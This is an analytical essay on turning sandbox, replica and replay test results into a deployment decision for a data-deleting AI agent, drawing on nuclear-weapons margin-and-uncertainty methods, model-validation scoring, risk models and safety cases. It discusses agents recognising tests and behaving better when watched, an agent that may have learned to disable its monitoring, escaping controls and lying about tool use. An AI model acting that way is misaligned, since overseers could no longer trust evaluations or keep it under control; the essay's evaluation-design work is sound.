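A more realistic test gives the agent fewer clues that it is being tested and usually predicts its behaviour in use better. If the realism comes from connections to live systems, those connections also raise the risk of harm during the test.

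But some kinds of realism carry little of this risk. Real customer requests, untidy folders and years of old messages make an environment more convincing without giving the agent new ways to affect the outside world. The software company can therefore copy these details freely, apart from private information, and use imitations of features that would give the agent new ways to do so, such as working passwords and an open internet connection.

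Replays of real conversations suggest that this can work for ordinary chats. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from conventional alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. In replays, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. They replayed text from real users without sending the model's replies to anyone.

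Ordinary tasks seldom give an agent the chance to do serious harm, so the company could add such a chance to a replayed task, for example by leaving an imitation administrator's password in a file. Because the addition might look out of place and lead the agent to recognise the test again, the company should measure awareness on the altered tasks too. It should also make sure the password doesn't work outside the test.

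## Deciding from evidence gathered at several levels

Once the software company has results from its sandbox, its copied systems and its replayed tasks, someone has to decide whether the agent may delete data without a person's approval. None of the results comes from letting the agent do this on live systems, and they probably won't all agree. The laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have faced a similar problem since 1992, when the United States stopped testing weapons by exploding them.

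### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

By 1992 the United States had carried out about 1,000 nuclear tests. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, confidence in the weapons depended heavily on the judgement of designers with experience of successful tests. In 1995 the president began requiring three laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) to assess every type of weapon each year and say whether the country needed another test. Meanwhile the weapons were ageing, and each replacement part could take a weapon further from the tested design.

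The laboratories can test some weapon parts separately, such as the system that fires the detonators. They also run subcritical experiments, which stop short of a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. They use the results in simulations that predict how the whole weapon would explode, and compare the simulations with records of past tests. These records have gaps because most tests measured broad results such as the yield (the energy released), and few explored conditions in which a weapon would barely work.

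In 2001 the laboratories began to organise this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. The National Academies' *Overview*, a chapter of an evaluation that Congress requested and received in 2008, explains it with a detonator. Suppose tests show that the detonator needs 100 volts, give or take 5, and the firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin *M* is 50 volts and the total uncertainty *U* is 15, so

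*M*/*U* = 50/15 = 3.3

Even if the system supplies only 140 volts and the detonator needs 105, there are 35 volts to spare. If *M*/*U* fell to 1, the two ranges would touch. Below 1, they would overlap, and the detonator might not fire.

The laboratories apply the same reasoning to each stage of the explosion. In most modern weapons, a first nuclear explosion, the primary, has to release enough energy to set off a second. The margin is the difference between the lowest yield the designers expect from the primary and the lowest that would set off the second explosion. Nobody can measure either yield in a bench test, so both numbers come largely from simulations.

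The ratio has to exceed 1, and the laboratories want it well above 1 because *U* is itself uncertain, but they have been vague about how far above. According to GAO, the 2003 paper that introduced the method said the margin should "significantly" exceed the uncertainty but did not define the word.

### What the National Academies criticised

The National Academies judged quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU) sound and valuable. Their chapter *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review* describes how Los Alamos used it on the W88, a submarine missile warhead with a small margin in its primary stage, and then made two design changes to widen that margin. But in the 2007 assessment, the laboratories explicitly applied QMU to only one measure of performance per warhead, and had not yet applied it to safety or security.

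The uncertainty was harder to calculate than the margin. As the National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology* explains, the laboratories had mostly varied the inputs to their simulations and recorded how much the results changed. This method can't reveal errors from physics the simulation leaves out. The simulations also had four adjustable values, called knobs, in place of processes that nobody understood in detail. Designers calibrated these knobs to past tests, so a good match with those tests was weak evidence that a simulation would be accurate in a new case.

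The National Academies' *Comparison and Contrast of the Use of QMU* reports that Livermore measured uncertainty as one standard deviation and Los Alamos as two. The same margin and data that gave a margin-to-uncertainty ratio of 3 at Livermore would therefore give 1.5 at Los Alamos.

According to GAO, a scientific council that reviewed the method in 2004 saw no evidence of any way, even in principle, to combine the margins for the separate stages into an overall probability that a weapon would work.

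Widening one margin can also create a different failure. The National Academies give the example of a design change that increases a weapon's yield but makes a nuclear explosion more likely in an accident. Similarly, training an AI agent to delete less data might teach it to overwrite data instead.

Perhaps the most useful criticism for AI is that "90% reliable" can mean two things. Suppose that manufacturing varies, so that 90% of devices work. Using two devices raises the chance that at least one works to 99%. Now suppose that all the devices are practically identical, and the designers are 90% confident that the material has a property they all need to work. With a second device, the chance that at least one works is still 90%. The National Academies recommend that the laboratories consider reporting these two kinds of uncertainty separately.

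An AI model is closer to the second case because every copy has the same parameters. Random sampling makes the copies' answers differ, but a flaw from training affects them all. If there is a 10% chance that an agent has learned to disable its monitoring, checking it with a second copy may not help much.

### What AI developers lack by comparison

A warhead's design stays nearly the same for decades, but OpenAI released the four ChatGPT models in its replay study within about eight months. The National Academies' *Summary* says that the laboratories could in principle certify a new warhead without a nuclear test if its design were "close" enough to tested ones, and asks them to look for ways to measure closeness. Nobody has such a measure for AI models either, and the rate of lying about tools tripled even between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

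AI developers also have no records of full tests for the worst failures. They have far more records of ordinary use than the weapons laboratories have of explosions, but a million routine conversations may not include one in which an agent had a real chance to escape its controls.

The third difference is that the weapons laboratories understand many of the physical processes in a nuclear explosion well enough to simulate them accurately, although GAO points out that they lack a complete set of equations. AI developers have comparable knowledge only of the ordinary software around the network, such as permissions and backups.

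Unlike warhead designers, AI developers can run the whole system thousands of times in a sandbox. However, an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently, which a warhead can't do.

### An invented example of combining errors

Suppose the software company estimates that its agent will destroy live data once in a million tasks, a rate of 10⁻⁶, and its limit is 10⁻⁵. It reached the estimate by starting with written scenarios and adjusting the result at each of three links. All the numbers here are invented:

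- The link from written scenarios to the sandbox may be wrong by a factor of 3.
- The link from the sandbox to the copied systems may be wrong by a factor of 5.
- The link from the copied systems to live use may be wrong by a factor of 2.

Because these errors multiply, it is easier to work with logarithms. The limit is ten times the estimate, so the margin is log₁₀ 10 = 1. The logarithms of 3, 5 and 2 are 0.477, 0.699 and 0.301. If the errors are independent, they will partly cancel on average, and the usual rule is to add their squares and take the square root:

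*U* = √(0.477² + 0.699² + 0.301²) = 0.898

This is a factor of about 8. The rate could then be as high as 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is still below the limit. *M*/*U* is 1/0.898, or 1.11, so the claim passes.

If the errors share a cause, they may all be in the same direction. For example, if the agent recognises the simpler tests more easily and behaves better in them, each link will understate the increase in failures. In the worst case, the factors multiply to 30, so the rate could be 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the claim would fail.

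| Relationship between the errors | Combined factor | Highest plausible rate | *M*/*U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 8 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.11 |
| Correlation of 0.14 between each pair | 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.00 |
| Fully shared | 30 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.68 |

The pass is fragile because, as the middle row shows, a correlation of only 0.14 between the errors removes the safety margin, and the company could hardly rule out a correlation that small.

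The result also depends on what "may be wrong by a factor of 3" means, the same problem that the weapons laboratories had with standard deviations. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit is about 1.3% when each factor represents two standard deviations and about 13% when each represents one. The factors may also be too small. The worst forecast from OpenAI's replays, for example, was wrong by a factor of 21.

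More tests on the weakest link would help, but perhaps not enough. If the company reduced the factor of 5 to 3, the ratio would rise to 1.35 for independent errors but only to 0.80 for shared ones. Widening the margin, as Los Alamos did with the W88, might work better. A safeguard that prevented nine losses in ten would lower the estimate to 10⁻⁷ and raise the ratio to 1.35 even if the errors were fully shared. But the company would need to test the safeguard separately and check that it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the agent.

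### Giving more weight to new and difficult tests

The calculation above treats each link as equally well tested once it has an error factor. Sornette, Davis and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Model Validation* (2005), propose a way to keep track of how much trust a model has earned. Each test multiplies the previous level of trust by

*F* = [tanh(*p*/*q* + 1/*c*)/tanh(1 + 1/*c*)]⁴

Here *p* measures how well the model fits the result, *q* is the reference level for all other explanations, and *c* is the novelty and importance of the test. For positive numbers, tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. When no exact likelihood is available, the researchers suggest three marks for fit and three for novelty. The formula then gives these multipliers:

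| Test | Poor fit (*p*/*q* = 0.1) | Marginal fit (*p*/*q* = 1) | Good fit (*p*/*q* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginally useful (*c* = 1) | 0.48 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Substantially new (*c* = 10) | 0.004 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Important (*c* = 100) | 0.0004 | 1 | 2.9 |

Trust in a model builds slowly but can be lost all at once. Researchers illustrated this by scoring seven tests of quantum mechanics, including the observation that groups of cold atoms can collapse into a single quantum state. Six of the tests each multiply trust by 2.9 and the seventh multiplies it by 2.4, for a combined factor of about 1,400. One poor result on another important test would reduce that factor to about 0.6, leaving less trust in the theory than at the start.

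Passing an easy test increases trust only a little, but many easy tests would increase it a lot if each one counted separately. Fifty successes at 1.16 would exceed the total for quantum mechanics. Sornette and colleagues therefore combine repetitions of the same experiment into a single test. Likewise, the software company should count a thousand sandbox tasks written from one template as one test, and a first test in an imitation built by another team as a separate one.

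Passing a test gives little or no reason to trust an agent more if an unsafe agent would be about as likely to pass as a safe one, because *p* and *q* are about equal and the multiplier is about 1.

An obvious weakness of the scheme is that experts have to choose *c*. Sornette and colleagues acknowledge that people may not know how informative a test was until long afterwards. They scored quantum mechanics after decades of success, so their example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show that the scheme would have guided physicists well at the time. The final number isn't a probability, and people still have to judge how high it needs to be. The company could at least record its marks for novelty before running the tests, so that it can't lower a test's mark because the agent failed it.

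### Validating a model of something that has not happened

AI researchers have begun to build risk models, which estimate the chance and size of a harm by tracing the steps that lead to it. A risk model of a cyberattack might include how many people attempt it, how often each step succeeds with an AI system's help, and how much damage a successful attack causes. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the obstacles.

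One obstacle, as in the invented example, is that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. If an attack has four steps and each succeeds half the time, the attack's chance of success is about 6% when the steps are independent, but 50% when one underlying skill decides all four. Modelling the connections explicitly takes a lot of work, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

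Nobody can check the final answer of these AI risk models. An insurer can compare a flood model with records of past floods, but the catastrophes in these models haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest partial validation, which means testing one component of a risk model when nobody can test the whole, though they don't claim this solves the problem.

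Suppose modellers assume that access to an AI system raises beginners' success at one step of an attack from 10% to 40%. Researchers could randomly give some beginners access, have all the beginners attempt a harmless version of the step, and compare the two groups. If success rises only to 20%, the modellers know that their 40% estimate is too high before they add the trial's results to the model. If the same people attempted two steps, researchers could also see whether those who succeed at one tend to succeed at the other. Neither trial would show how many criminals will try the attack or how defenders will respond.

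Modellers can also change each input and see whether the conclusion changes. This shows which inputs deserve more research, but not whether the model is right. The National Academies raised the same objection when the weapons laboratories used their simulations to estimate the simulations' own errors.

Partial validation does not account for scenarios missing from the model. Workshop participants noted that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can be enough for choosing which of two safeguards to pay for first, since both may matter in the scenarios the model covers, but it cannot show that a risk is below a limit. If the rates for the scenarios the company thought of add up to 10⁻⁶, the true total could still be above 10⁻⁵.

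### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The software company's safety case might start with the claim that the agent will destroy live data in no more than one task in 100,000. Narrower claims would support this one, such as that the sandbox predicts the rate on the copied systems, that the automatic check doesn't rely on the same labels as the agent, and that the agent's account can't reach the backups. Each would have its own evidence, such as paired tests for the first and ordinary software tests for the last.

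This format can include kinds of evidence that don't fit into one formula. A permission that limits the damage to an hour's work supports the decision even if nobody knows how often the agent will make a mistake. But a persuasive argument can leave out a hazard. Jackson and colleagues point out that safety cases are not meant to cover every risk or to estimate likelihoods, and recommend including the results of risk models as evidence in safety cases.

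A safety case also has to change when the system does. Jackson and colleagues suggest listing a risk model's assumptions, with the evidence for each, and reviewing the model when something important changes rather than only on fixed dates. The release of a more capable AI model would be such a change. If the company changes the language model in its agent, for example, the tests of the backup may still be valid, but the company needs to repeat the paired tests.

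Someone other than the author should check the argument. Jackson and colleagues say that an organisation should not audit a developer to which it also provides services. Independence is difficult in the nuclear programme, where the laboratories assess the weapons they designed. The National Academies thought outsiders could review the laboratories' approach but lacked the expertise to do the analysis themselves. The Academies favoured having the laboratories review each other's work, each using its own simulations. AI developers could do something similar if they were willing to give a competitor or an outside evaluator enough access.

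### Whether the numbers are worth having

The main objection to this arithmetic is that it makes guesses look like measurements. A ratio of 1.11 seems precise, but it depends on three estimated error factors. Jackson and colleagues report the same worry about detailed risk models, which can give a false sense of accuracy when their inputs are poor. A manager who sees only that the ratio is above 1 may approve an agent she would have questioned if the engineers had told her they were unsure.

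People make assumptions whether or not they write them down. An engineer who says that the agent "seems safe" after good sandbox results is assuming something about how those results relate to live use, but nobody can tell what. Jackson and colleagues argue that building a risk model is useful even before anyone has filled in all the numbers, because it shows which assumptions matter and where evidence is missing. In the invented example, the calculation shows that the decision depends on whether the errors share a cause. The company might never have considered this if it had only discussed whether each test went well.

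The reply is a convincing reason to do the calculation, but it doesn't justify approving the agent on the basis of one ratio above 1. The company should report both 1.11 and 0.68 and explain why they differ. It should also keep a person approving deletions while it checks whether the agent's recognition of tests affects all three links.
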